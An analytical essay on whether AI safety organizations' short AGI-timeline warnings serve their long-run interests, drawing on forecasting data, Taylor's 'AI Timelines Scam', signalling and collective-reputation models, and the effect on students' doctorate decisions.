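# Whether short-timeline messaging works against safety organizations' own long-run interests

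## The incentive charge and the reply that exaggeration would not pay

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, campaigns, training programmes, research groups and grantmakers whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The term excludes AI companies, even those that employ many safety researchers. Some safety organizations warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, may be only a few years away. Critics respond with the incentive charge, which is that such warnings benefit the people who give them. Urgency brings donations, recruits and press coverage, so an organization that depends on these has a reason to say that time is short, or to talk itself into believing it. The long-run defence against this charge is that an organization that wants lasting influence would not exaggerate, because doing so would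 eventually drive away researchers and staff and damage its credibility. How well this defence works depends mostly on ordinary facts about careers, exhaustion, hiring and trust, and on who bears the harm when these go wrong.

### Timelines, medians and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and careful forecasters give it as probabilities spread over years. In an earlier forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, put about 28% on transformative AI (roughly, AI able to upend civilization) arriving before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. He put 35% on the following term, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on everything later. His median, the date by which he thought arrival was as likely as not, fell between 2029 and 2033, because the running total passes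 50% during the second term. Reporting only a single year from that window leaves out the 28% chance of arrival before it and the 37% chance of arrival after it. The late tail can be very long. His 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

The mode, or single most likely year, usually comes before the median because the long tail pulls the median later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the median from a newer model. That comparison exaggerates how much the forecasters changed their minds.

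Forecasters also mean different things by "arrival". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown. This is a strong example of short-timeline messaging, which covers any public statement that such AI will or may well arrive within a few years, whether or not the speaker names a date.

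People may make different decisions when they hear a single date for AGI than when they hear a probability distribution. If someone thinks a book has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, it keeps four-fifths of its expected value and may well be worth writing. A person who has only heard "AGI in 2029" will probably drop the idea. Short-timeline messaging could therefore cause some of the harm that critics attribute to it even if nobody exaggerates.

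### What safety organizations live on

Safety organizations differ in how much they gain from urgency. A campaign needs supporters who are worried enough to give money and turn up now. A training programme needs applicants and, later, employers who want its graduates. Research groups depend on senior people, who take years to train. Grantmakers already have money, but they need good projects to fund and donors who stay convinced.

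Forecasters and evaluators depend more directly on being believed. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published scenarios, timeline updates and proposals for regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Attention gets a group like that a first hearing, but it needs a record of sound judgement to be invited back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, depends on trust even more. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), it aims to assess the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the whole industry, and such an assessment is of no use to people who distrust its measurements. Other people's warnings also rest on METR's work. Lifland and colleagues said the biggest single influence on their November forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

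So campaigns are probably the most tempted to exaggerate and evaluators the least, but evaluators probably face the largest penalty if caught and campaigns the smallest.

### Taylor's essay and its critics

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, made a much-discussed version of the charge in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people who promise big results soon raise more money than people who don't. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The EU later put hundreds of millions of euros into his Human Brain Project, which did not produce a simulated human brain. She also argued that fear of others building AGI soon leads people to conclude that "we" must build it first and discuss it in private, and that both conclusions channel resources and trust towards whoever raises the alarm. She compared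 this with the "missile gap", the inflated Soviet lead that helped justify a larger American arsenal. Finally, she argued that the AI field punishes its doubters, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus more recently.

Taylor's argument did not depend on anyone lying. In the comments, she gave the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who ran a pyramid scheme whose dynamics worked regardless of what he admitted to himself. She did not try to refute the technical case for short timelines. She said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found that case convincing.

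Most of her examples concerned companies and large scientific projects. One commenter objected that the people they knew who were pushing short timelines mostly worked in nonprofits. The charge against safety organizations comes more from another commenter's reply to this objection than from the essay. That commenter argued that nonprofits and academics have, if anything, more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they provide advice, and advice is valuable when a technology has great opportunities and great risks.

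The best objection in the thread was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, and several people sketched one. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when inflated promises failed and funding collapsed, feared another bubble. They regarded long timelines as properly sceptical and scientifically respectable, and a commenter listed prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had publicly said AGI was far off. Another pointed out that a researcher who says AGI is distant but narrow AI is profound gets most of the benefit of sounding important and little of the embarrassment. Taylor denied that the opposite essay would have been as strong, though she granted that people were also drawn towards mainstream views, including medium and long timelines.

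This objection seriously weakens the charge as a claim about the whole AI field, where the pressures run both ways and nobody in the thread could work out their net effect. It is less effective against the charge as applied to safety organizations. A machine-learning professor in 2019 could lose standing by sounding excitable, but a nonprofit that exists to reduce risks from advanced AI would have had trouble raising money by saying the danger was sixty years off.

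Safety organizations may also sound more urgent than their forecasts for an innocent reason. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so an extra year of work probably matters more. A planner can therefore focus on early arrival while thinking it less likely than not. Outsiders who see only the plans may mistake them for a prediction.

Events have since favoured the people Taylor criticized, at least on the direction of AI progress. In 2019, one commenter described AI professionals as managing a hype cycle before an inevitable crash. Six years later, the same commenter conceded having badly underrated AI's practical impact. The "boosters", whatever their motives, had been right that most people underestimated AI. Taylor agreed that she had also underestimated progress, but she objected to calling hyperbole correct and stood by her prediction that there would be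 no runaway self-improvement by 2037. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued with the essay in 2019, now sounds more urgent than almost anyone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and mostly only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd, who had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, had himself forecast a 32% score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was more bullish than most forecasts, but the actual score was 94% by September. Fast progress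 on benchmarks and revenue does not settle when AGI will arrive. Still, anyone who discounted short-timeline talk as hype over this period would have ended up further from the truth. The record can't show why people held their views, but people can benefit financially from a belief that is also correct.

### Deliberate exaggeration, bent belief and selection

People who make the charge often run together three different claims, and the long-run defence does not meet them equally well.

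The charge of deliberate exaggeration is that leaders privately expect AGI later than they say in public, because urgency raises money. Critics currently aim this charge mostly at AI companies. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that such a scheme would be "incredibly dumb" and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence for short timelines. In the same survey, as Todd notes, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about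 2054.

In the **bent belief** version of the charge, the leaders are sincere, but their incentives have biased them. They check arguments that AGI will arrive in 2028 less carefully than arguments for 2045, and their friends, funders and colleagues do the same. Taylor's Madoff remark fits this version. Secrecy makes the bias harder to detect. Some people in the 2019 thread defended keeping technical reasons for short timelines private, in case they helped someone build AGI sooner, but outsiders then can't check those reasons.

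Selection can give a safety organization shorter timelines than the population it draws on, even if everyone in it is honest and careful and nobody's beliefs change. Suppose that one in ten well-informed people expects AGI within a few years, and that those people are five times as likely as the rest to found or join a safety organization. They will then make up about 36% of the staff. If funders also prefer applicants who share their sense of urgency, that share will be even higher.

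### The long-run defence, premise by premise

The defence tends to turn up as a remark rather than a worked-out argument. Its strongest version would go something like this:

1. The organization wants influence over many years, and not only next year's budget.
2. That influence depends on assets that are slow to build: trained researchers, experienced staff, talented people working outside the AI companies, and a reputation for being right.
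3. Exaggerating how near AGI is destroys those assets in four ways.
   - Students skip or abandon research training that would finish "too late".
   - Staff work as though every month were the last chance, and burn out.
   - Researchers decide that only work inside the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) can matter in time, and go there.
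   - The date passes without AGI, and people stop listening.
4. The organization itself bears enough of this loss to outweigh what the exaggeration brought in.
5. Its leaders can foresee this and will act on it.
6. So the organization will not exaggerate, and when it gives a short timeline, outsiders should take that as its honest reading of the evidence.

This reply is a serious argument against the charge of deliberate exaggeration. Premise 5 does not rule out distorted beliefs, because leaders who don't know they are exaggerating cannot decide to stop. The reply barely applies to selection, where nobody chose to exaggerate.

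Sincere belief in short timelines also weakens premise 3. If AGI arrives in 2028, a student who gave up a doctorate due in 2031 has lost little. Leaders who really expect AGI by 2028 will not see abandoned doctorates as much of a loss, and may encourage them. The same applies, less strongly, to burnout and moves into the labs, so these losses deter only an organization that suspects its timeline is wrong.

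Lost credibility ought to be different, since it follows when the date passes, whatever the speaker believed. But speakers lose credibility only if the audience remembers the forecast. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine expects that in 2028 people will find that timelines are a little longer than they had thought and that AGI is still just around the corner, and proposes agreeing in advance to reconsider if things then look basically as they did in 2025. Audiences that do check past forecasts may still judge them unfairly if they treat every false alarm as a mistake. A false alarm is a warning followed by no event in the period it covered, even if the warning was reasonable when given. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 28% chance, they will fail to happen 72%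 of the time.

The hype-cycle commenter of 2019 made part of the defence explicitly, saying that a real expert's smartest long-run course is to say only true things. The commenter also said that experts can still choose what to emphasize, which leaves a loophole. "AGI could be here by 2028" is true even if the chance is only 10%. An organization can repeat that sentence for years, and never mention the 90% chance that AGI won't arrive by then, without saying anything false that could be held against it.

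Premise 4 is the least secure. In Taylor's version of the boy who cried wolf, exaggerated threats weaken a community's ability to track and respond to real ones, so the harm falls on the whole community, of which the exaggerator is only one member. Outsiders may not distinguish carefully between members. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece on a campaign group's website, groups a researcher who quit Anthropic in alarm with a colleague who stayed, calls them both "Tech Bros", and says the public is growing suspicious of their claims. Where a field has a shared reputation, meaning credibility that outsiders assign to all its members together, one organization can receive the donations while much of the disbelief falls on the others.

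That leaves the questions of how large each of the four harms is and who ends up bearing it. A student may miss out on a doctorate because of a timeline that brought a training programme one more applicant. However large the student's loss, the programme has no selfish reason to keep quiet unless that loss eventually hurts the programme more than the extra applicant helped it.

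## When a later cost restrains an organization now

A simple inequality captures this comparison between a gain now and a loss later. Suppose an organization is deciding whether to announce that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and cares only about its own interests. The announcement pays if

G > s × (1 − q) × d^T × C

where

- G is what the organization gains now, in donations, recruits or attention;
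- C is the later cost, to everyone affected, if the date passes without AGI, in the same units as G;
- s is the share of that cost that falls on the organization;
- q is the organization's own probability that AGI will arrive in time;
- d is the yearly discount factor, so a cost of 1 next year weighs as much as a cost of d today;
- T is the number of years until the cost falls.

An organization that really expects AGI by the date can mostly ignore the harm it would suffer if the date passed without AGI, because it thinks that probably won't happen. An organization that is exaggerating expects to suffer that harm. The long-run defence relies on this difference.

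### A worked example

If G = 1, C = 5, d = 0.85 and T = 4, a cost of 5 that arrives in four years weighs about 2.61 today. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. We can compare a sceptic, who privately gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the date, with a believer, who gives it 80%.

| | Bears the whole cost (s = 1) | Bears 30% of the cost (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
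| Sceptic (q = 0.1) | Expects to lose 2.35 and stays silent | Expects to lose 0.70 and speaks |
| Believer (q = 0.8) | Expects to lose 0.52 and speaks | Expects to lose 0.16 and speaks |

When the organization bears the whole cost, only the believer makes the announcement, so it is evidence of sincerity. Similarly, a long warranty is evidence of a good fridge, because a company that makes bad fridges expects to pay for more repairs. Economists call this costly signalling, and it works only if the signal costs more for those who are faking. The sceptic makes the announcement too once s falls below about 0.43, so at 0.3 it no longer helps outsiders tell the two apart. Below about 0.38, even an organization certain that AGI would not arrive in time would make the announcement.

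Outsiders usually don't know s. If they think that half of the organizations that might speak are believers, and that there is an even chance that s is low enough for sceptics to speak too, then hearing the message should raise their estimate that the speaker is sincere from a half to two-thirds. That is some evidence of sincerity, but much less than the defence needs. Even a perfect signal of sincerity would show only that the speaker believes the forecast, and the believer's 80% could still be badly wrong.

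A penalty strong enough to stop sceptics also silences some honest people. With s = 1, an organization gains from speaking only if it puts the probability above about 62%. One that shared Kokotajlo's earlier 28% would expect to lose about 1.88 and would keep quiet, even though such a chance surely deserves a warning. The obvious solution is to announce the 28%, which should bring a smaller penalty if AGI doesn't arrive, as long as the audience remembers the number as well as the date.

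An organization expects to lose less from a wrong forecast when the date is distant. A sceptic who names a date ten years away expects to lose only about 0.89, even with s = 1, and so makes the forecast anyway. A forecast for a specific year in the near future is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a distant one. The weakest evidence is an undated warning that AGI is a few years away, because no particular year can prove it wrong.

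The gain also depends on how the audience reasons. If donors realize that sceptics would say the same thing, they should respond less. If their response falls by half, so that G = 0.5, the sceptic who bears 30% of the cost will go quiet again. But then only believers are speaking, which gives donors a reason to respond again. The likely result is in between, with some sceptics speaking and donors partly discounting what they hear. This helps only to the extent that donors realize sceptics may be speaking too, and many people who give money or attention to a campaign will not.

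### Leaders who leave and projects that close

The people who decide what an organization announces may have left before the cost arrives. The economist Jean Tirole accounted for this in a model of group reputation, in the 1993 working paper that became *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by multiplying each person's discount factor by the probability that they would still be around in the next period. A leader with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance of leaving each year has an effective discount factor of about 0.855, close to the 0.85 in the example above. If the chance of leaving rises to 30%, the effective factor falls to 0.665. The sceptical leader then expects to lose only 0.88 and makes the announcement, even with s = 1. An organization that had the same discount factor of 0.95 and expected to last would put the loss at about 3.67.

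So when tenures are short, the prospect of later damage may not restrain an organization, even if that damage would be severe. The same is true of temporary projects. A campaign with two years of funding doesn't have to worry about what its donors will think of it in year four. And a founder who can close one organization and start another under a new name can leave most of the blame with the old one.

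But leaders don't always escape the cost by leaving. Many still care about the cause after they move on, and their reputations follow them. AI safety is a small field, so funders and senior researchers tend to know who ran which project. A founder is much more likely to get a fresh start with the general public than with a grantmaker who funded the previous project. Leaders who need the same few funders again therefore have more reason to be careful than those whose campaigns can always find new supporters.

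### Shared reputation

An organization also bears less of the cost if outsiders blame the whole field. Tirole argues that group reputations exist because outsiders see individual records imperfectly. Members would have no reason to protect the group's name if outsiders saw nothing of individual records, and the name wouldn't matter if outsiders saw everything, because they would judge each member separately.

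In his model, clients hire suppliers of three kinds. Honest suppliers never cheat, dishonest ones always do, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of trust. A supplier whom the client trusts gets a better task, worth B to the supplier instead of b. In the simplest version, a client has a fixed probability x of finding out that a supplier has cheated before. Opportunists then stay honest if

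G < x × δ × (B − b)

where G is the gain from cheating each time and δ is the discount factor, including the chance of leaving. The right-hand side is the value of being trusted, reduced by delay and by the chance that nobody notices. Here x does roughly the job that s did above. If outsiders can't trace a false alarm to the organization that raised it, that organization has little to lose.

Suppose ten safety organizations share a reputation and each bears a tenth of any damage to it. A sceptic among them who exaggerates gains 1 and expects to lose about 0.23, while the field expects to lose 2.35. If all ten exaggerate and the damage simply adds up, each gains 1 and expects to lose 2.35. They would all be better off if they all stopped, but none gains by stopping alone. The damage probably doesn't simply add up, since the tenth organization to name a year that proves too early may do little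 further harm to a reputation the first nine have already damaged. That makes the tenth organization even less likely to hold back.

Tirole also showed how a bad reputation can perpetuate itself. A clean record is valuable only if clients trust people who have one. When a group has a bad reputation, clients don't trust even members with clean records, so honesty earns little and opportunists cheat, which confirms the clients' suspicions. The same group can therefore settle into either an honest state or a corrupt one. In one version of the model, a single episode of widespread cheating leaves the group corrupt forever. Clients can't tell newcomers from old cheats, so newcomers are distrusted for what their elders did and have no reason to behave better. A crackdown lasting one period doesn't reverse this. Tirole described this asymmetry as an example, not a general result.

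If something similar happens in AI safety, concern for long-run reputation restrains organizations least when the field has already lost credibility. Organizations that outsiders already group with alarmists have little to lose by becoming alarmist. The comparison is limited because an organization can raise a false alarm in good faith, whereas a supplier who cheats knows it. Tirole's model also includes suppliers who are honest without any incentive, and there are certainly people like that in AI safety.

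Groups can protect themselves by expelling members. In Tirole's example, a car buyer doesn't know who built the car, but the workers still have a reason to do good work because their employer can see who did bad work and fire them. AI safety has no such employer, and anyone can start a safety organization. But large grantmakers could partly fill this role, since they know organizations individually and can look up what each one predicted. A grantmaker that stopped funding careless forecasters would raise s for every organization that depends on its money. This wouldn't work if the grantmaker shared the same inflated timeline, and it wouldn't affect organizations that rely on small donations from the public.

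### Forecasters who sell publicity

The defence assumes that people who want a lasting reputation don't exaggerate. Economic forecasters are a good test because many publish forecasts under their firm's name every year and soon find out how accurate they were.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) distinguishes heavy users of forecasts, who monitor accuracy closely, from occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time. The working-paper version models this as a pay scheme. Forecasters lose pay for missing the true value, and those who predict it exactly split a bonus, which represents publicity. If only accuracy counts, forecasters with the same information all predict the average outcome. If only publicity counts, they spread out until the share making each prediction matches the probability that it will come true.

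If 100 forecasters all think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and care only about publicity, ten of them will predict that it will arrive by then and 90 that it won't. Both positions are worth the same, because each of the ten has a 10% chance of sharing the credit with nine others, while each of the 90 has a 90% chance of sharing it with 89 others. A casual observer would see disagreement, even though they all privately agree on the probability. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) reaches a similar result for forecasting competitions. With enough competitors, they do best by picking an outcome at random according to its real probability and declaring it certain.

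To test their theory, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay close to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, would stray from it. Corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.82 for independent forecasters, who also had the largest errors. Straying from the consensus generally reduced accuracy, and of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

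This is a problem for the defence, because the independent forecasters had reputations to protect and faced a public test every year, yet this clearly didn't keep their forecasts close to the consensus. They may have been worse at forecasting, or overconfident, and the kind of firm explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the consensus.

One reason may be that the press treated winners and losers differently. *Business Week* profiled the previous year's most accurate forecaster, with a photograph, and the publisher of *Blue Chip* held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. Laster and colleagues note that reporters had strong reasons not to draw attention to the worst forecasters, who might otherwise stop taking part. This makes C small in the inequality. They also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", that forecasters gain publicity from extreme views whether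 or not they turn out to be right, because journalists looking for a perennial optimist or pessimist know whom to call. This hypothesis fits a safety organization better than their main model does, since a campaign collects its donations long before anyone knows whether its predicted date was right.

However, a desire for publicity doesn't explain why forecasters would err towards short timelines rather than long ones. In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters err in both directions and the average stays roughly right. Their data also showed no real tendency for particular industries to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If attention were all that mattered, some safety organizations would try to stand out by predicting AGI unusually late, such as in 2090.

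Impatience could partly explain a bias towards early dates. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before then, but as no only at the end, so forecasters who want credit soon have a reason to lean towards yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus were substantially inflated when an event could happen early. Metaculus forecasters aren't raising money from donors, so some of this bias could remain even if safety organizations had no financial interest in early dates.

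### When reputation makes forecasters cautious

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the defence better support. It compares forecasters who want the market to think them well informed with forecasters who want to win a contest. Both groups have some evidence of their own in addition to what everyone knows.

Suppose the public evidence about AGI points to 2050, a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 2040. But an audience that hears 2040 and takes it as honest can work out that the forecaster's own evidence pointed to 2030. The forecaster thinks 2030 is probably too early, and would look better informed later if people thought the forecaster's evidence had pointed to 2040, so the forecaster says 2045. A forecaster who wants to look well informed therefore moves the forecast towards the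 consensus.

In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, the same forecaster says about 2038, because a forecast slightly earlier than 2040 is nearly as likely to be right and fewer competitors would share the prize. As in the work of Laster and colleagues, competition pushes forecasters away from the consensus.

Ottaviani and Sørensen add that forecasters can't keep fooling a sophisticated audience about how good their evidence is. Once the audience expects forecasters to shade their forecasts, it can no longer take the exact number at face value, and forecasts become vaguer. In the simplest case, a forecaster can credibly say only "earlier than you think" or "later than you think".

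The cautious forecast depends on what the audience already believes. If we swap the dates, so that the audience expects AGI in 2030 and the forecaster's own evidence points to 2050, the honest forecast is still 2040, but the cautious one is now 2035. An organization whose donors and colleagues all expect AGI very soon could therefore exaggerate how soon it will arrive, so as not to look badly informed to them. This goes slightly beyond the model, since Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the forecaster and the audience start from the same public evidence. But it suggests that concern for reputation protects against exaggeration only if the audience doesn't already expect AGI sooner than the honest forecast.

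The caution arises when forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Forecasters who know they are good want to show it, and they can do so by exaggerating, because better-informed people tend to have forecasts further from the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) cites evidence that older, more established economic forecasters make more extreme predictions, which turn out to be less accurate. Under the defence, we would expect the opposite, at least if established forecasters have the most to lose.

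Marinovic and colleagues also combined the two motives in one model and fitted it to 1,318 forecasts of US growth in *Business Week* from 1972 to 2004. An honest forecaster should have given private evidence a weight of about 0.13 and public evidence the rest. The actual forecasters gave private evidence a weight of about 0.27. The estimate of the reputational motive was too small to distinguish from zero.

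These estimates don't establish that competition outweighs reputation in practice, because they can't show why forecasters made the forecasts they did. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern without any strategy. They also found that forecasts in an anonymous survey, where nobody could win publicity, were even more spread out than the public ones, though forecasters may just have sent the same numbers to both surveys. Gemmi and Valchev (2026) give stronger evidence of strategy in *Biased surveys*. They found that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to common information, and that these biases disappear in data from settings without strategic incentives.

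### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Safety organizations are most suspect because they want people to act on their forecasts by donating, changing careers or supporting regulation. The work on reputation and contests mostly leaves this motive out, since the forecasters in its models don't care what people do with the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen call forecasters who do care "partisan" and set them aside.

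Stock analysts are a better comparison. Their employers may want business from the companies they assess, and the analysts may want access to those companies' managers. Marinovic and colleagues review evidence that more optimistic analysts do better in their careers, even after controlling for accuracy. So a one-sided incentive can persist even when people watch a profession closely and results arrive quickly. Marinovic and colleagues also added this kind of incentive to their model, and found that the bias grows with the reward and shrinks as public information improves. Public information about when AGI will arrive is much poorer than information about a large company's next earnings, which leaves more room for bias.

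Research that Marinovic and colleagues cite gives the defence some support. It found that analysts' personal reputations restrain them when they have conflicts of interest, and that analysts become less biased when more of them compete. A safety organization with rivals who check its claims probably has less room to exaggerate than one whose audience hears nobody else. This depends on the rivals having different interests, because organizations that all raise money from the same fear won't correct one another as reliably as organizations that disagree about it.

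Analysts' forecasts are also checked against results within months. AGI may take decades to arrive, and people may still disagree about whether it has. The delay and the disagreement both weaken the link between a forecast and its consequences for the forecaster. A dated forecast of a specific capability strengthens that link, which is a reason to trust organizations that make such forecasts a little more than those that don't.

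### Exaggeration that nobody plans

The inequality describes a leader who knows the real odds and compares gains with losses. If incentives have distorted the leader's beliefs, q is wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance, but a leader surrounded by worried donors and colleagues has come to believe 80%. With s = 1, the real expected cost of speaking is 2.35, but the leader thinks it is 0.52 and speaks. The message is sincere, but the belief behind it came partly from the incentive. A harsher penalty helps only if it makes the leader recheck the evidence. With these numbers, C would have to nearly double, to about 9.6, before a leader who believes 80% would hesitate.

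Selection can skew what an audience hears even when no organization miscalculates. Suppose that organizations' honest probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the average is 50%. Under the full penalty (s = 1), only those above about 62% make the announcement, and their average is about 81%. Because the penalty keeps the less confident organizations quiet, an audience that hears only from those who speak gets a much higher figure than the field as a whole believes.

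Later losses could still reduce exaggeration even if no one foresees them. Organizations that repeatedly predict dates that turn out wrong might lose their funders and close, while more careful ones survive. But each round would take years, and the process would work only if funders remembered what each organization had said. Meanwhile, new organizations would keep forming, and the people most eager to start them would often be those who think the least time is left.

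## Doctoral training cut short or never begun

Trained researchers take longer to replace than any other asset in the long-run defence. A doctorate usually takes about five years. A student who expects AGI in three years will assume that most of the degree's benefit is lost, and may take a job or a short course instead of starting one, or leave one unfinished.

Students who leave a doctorate or never start one mainly give up the chance to learn to lead research. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, describe a research lead as someone who comes up with ideas, picks out the promising ones and decides how to respond to the results. They estimate that learning this takes around five years. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell straight away whether it is promising, so a well-supervised student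 gets feedback every week instead of twice a year. They don't think a doctorate is the best preparation for most other jobs in AI safety, including engineering and operations, so someone who skips one to run an organization's finances has probably lost nothing.

### One forecast, two decisions

Gleave and colleagues say that becoming a research lead looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better with ten, which would leave about five for useful work. A commenter objected that people confuse "within ten years" with "in about ten years", and that if AGI could arrive in nine years or in one, nobody can count on having five years left after the doctorate. Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate makes someone's research three times as good, being useful in half of those futures may be enough.

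We can test this with Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which has a median around the middle of 2031. Suppose a student can start either a research job or a five-year doctorate in January 2027, and only work done before AGI arrives matters. If the student treats the median as the date AGI will arrive, the job offers four and a half useful years and the doctorate offers none, so no doctorate, however good, would be worth starting.

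Using the whole forecast changes the answer. The table uses one typical arrival time for each period and, for now, assigns no value to work done during the doctorate.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Assumed wait | Useful years in the job | Useful years after the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 4 years | 4 | 0 |
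| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 8 years | 8 | 3 |
| Later | 24% | 20 years | 20 | 15 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | | 7.5 | 4.0 |

The doctorate is now worth doing if it makes each later year of work at least about 1.9 times as valuable. If the student's research during the doctorate is half as useful as the job would have been, the threshold drops to about 1.4. If instead work counts for half as much when AGI arrives after 2037, because more people will have worked on the problem by then, the threshold rises from 1.9 to about 2.3.

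Most of the doctorate's value comes from the last row. Under a much shorter forecast, with 60% in the first period, 25% in the second, 5% in the third and 10% later, the threshold is still only about 2.4, because a 10% chance of a long career is worth a lot. But if that last 10% moves into the 2033–2037 period, the doctorate has to make the student's work more than six times as valuable. So the decision can depend on a part of the forecast that public statements about AGI rarely mention and nobody can estimate well.

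Lawsen (2023), a career adviser, did a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. At the time, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was July 2027, but there was a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. Excluding a 9% chance that the question had already resolved, Lawsen concluded that delaying a career by six years would leave it with about 45% of its value. A doctorate that made someone a bit more than twice as effective would therefore make up for the delay. The calculation assumed that work after AGI would be useless, which Lawsen thought very unlikely.

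A student who took this advice and started that autumn would finish a five-year doctorate in 2028. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the student will have made a reasonable choice but lost most of the benefit they expected from it.

### Students who left

The best-known case is an undergraduate, Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI would kill her before she could graduate. She told Forbes that she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she has since taken a technical writing job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't intend to return to MIT.

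Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who served in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different argument, which doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year off a short career. He thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy maybe five or six. Two more years of college would use up 40% of someone's working life if they had five years left, but less than 7% if they had thirty, and they would benefit from the degree for the other 28. Jurković's argument was conditional, but it is easy to remember the conclusion and forget the condition.

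Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years and that claims to the contrary were marketing hype. Landymore, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, also pointed to signs that progress was stalling. That assessment now looks wrong, because results have since far exceeded most of the forecasts Todd examined. Most of the five-year period Marcus gave is still ahead.

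Neither case involves a doctorate, and Landymore doesn't report whose forecasts persuaded Blair. But a safety organization probably gained a worker about two years early, since Blair would have graduated in 2027 if she had stayed for a normal four-year degree.

The evidence about doctorates themselves is thinner. In a 2024 survey by MATS, which runs AI safety research fellowships, one former fellow said they would pause their PhD "for the foreseeable future" to join Anthropic. They wanted to do useful safety research, gain experience with frontier models and build up savings, and didn't mention timelines. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, an undergraduate considers dropping out, cites markets and forecasts that put AGI around 2028 to 2030, and notes that they couldn't get a PhD before 2031. But they also fear a brutal job market for computer science graduates and doubt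 that they have the talent for research. *Letter to a PhD student*, by Bessis, answers someone worried about AGI in one to three years. Bessis considers AGI unlikely that soon, but thinks that saying so would be too easy an answer.

### What nobody has counted

No study seems to have isolated the effect of timelines on how many people start or finish doctorates related to AI safety. The available figures cover only people who completed fellowships, so they leave out anyone who stayed at university and anyone who left but never found a position in the field.

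The MATS survey covered 72 people, or 46% of participants in its first four programmes. Of these 72, 20% had a PhD, 40% had a master's as their highest degree and 40% had only a bachelor's. Some of the 80% without a PhD were already doing one, and we can't tell from these figures how many of the rest would otherwise have done one, or how many still will.

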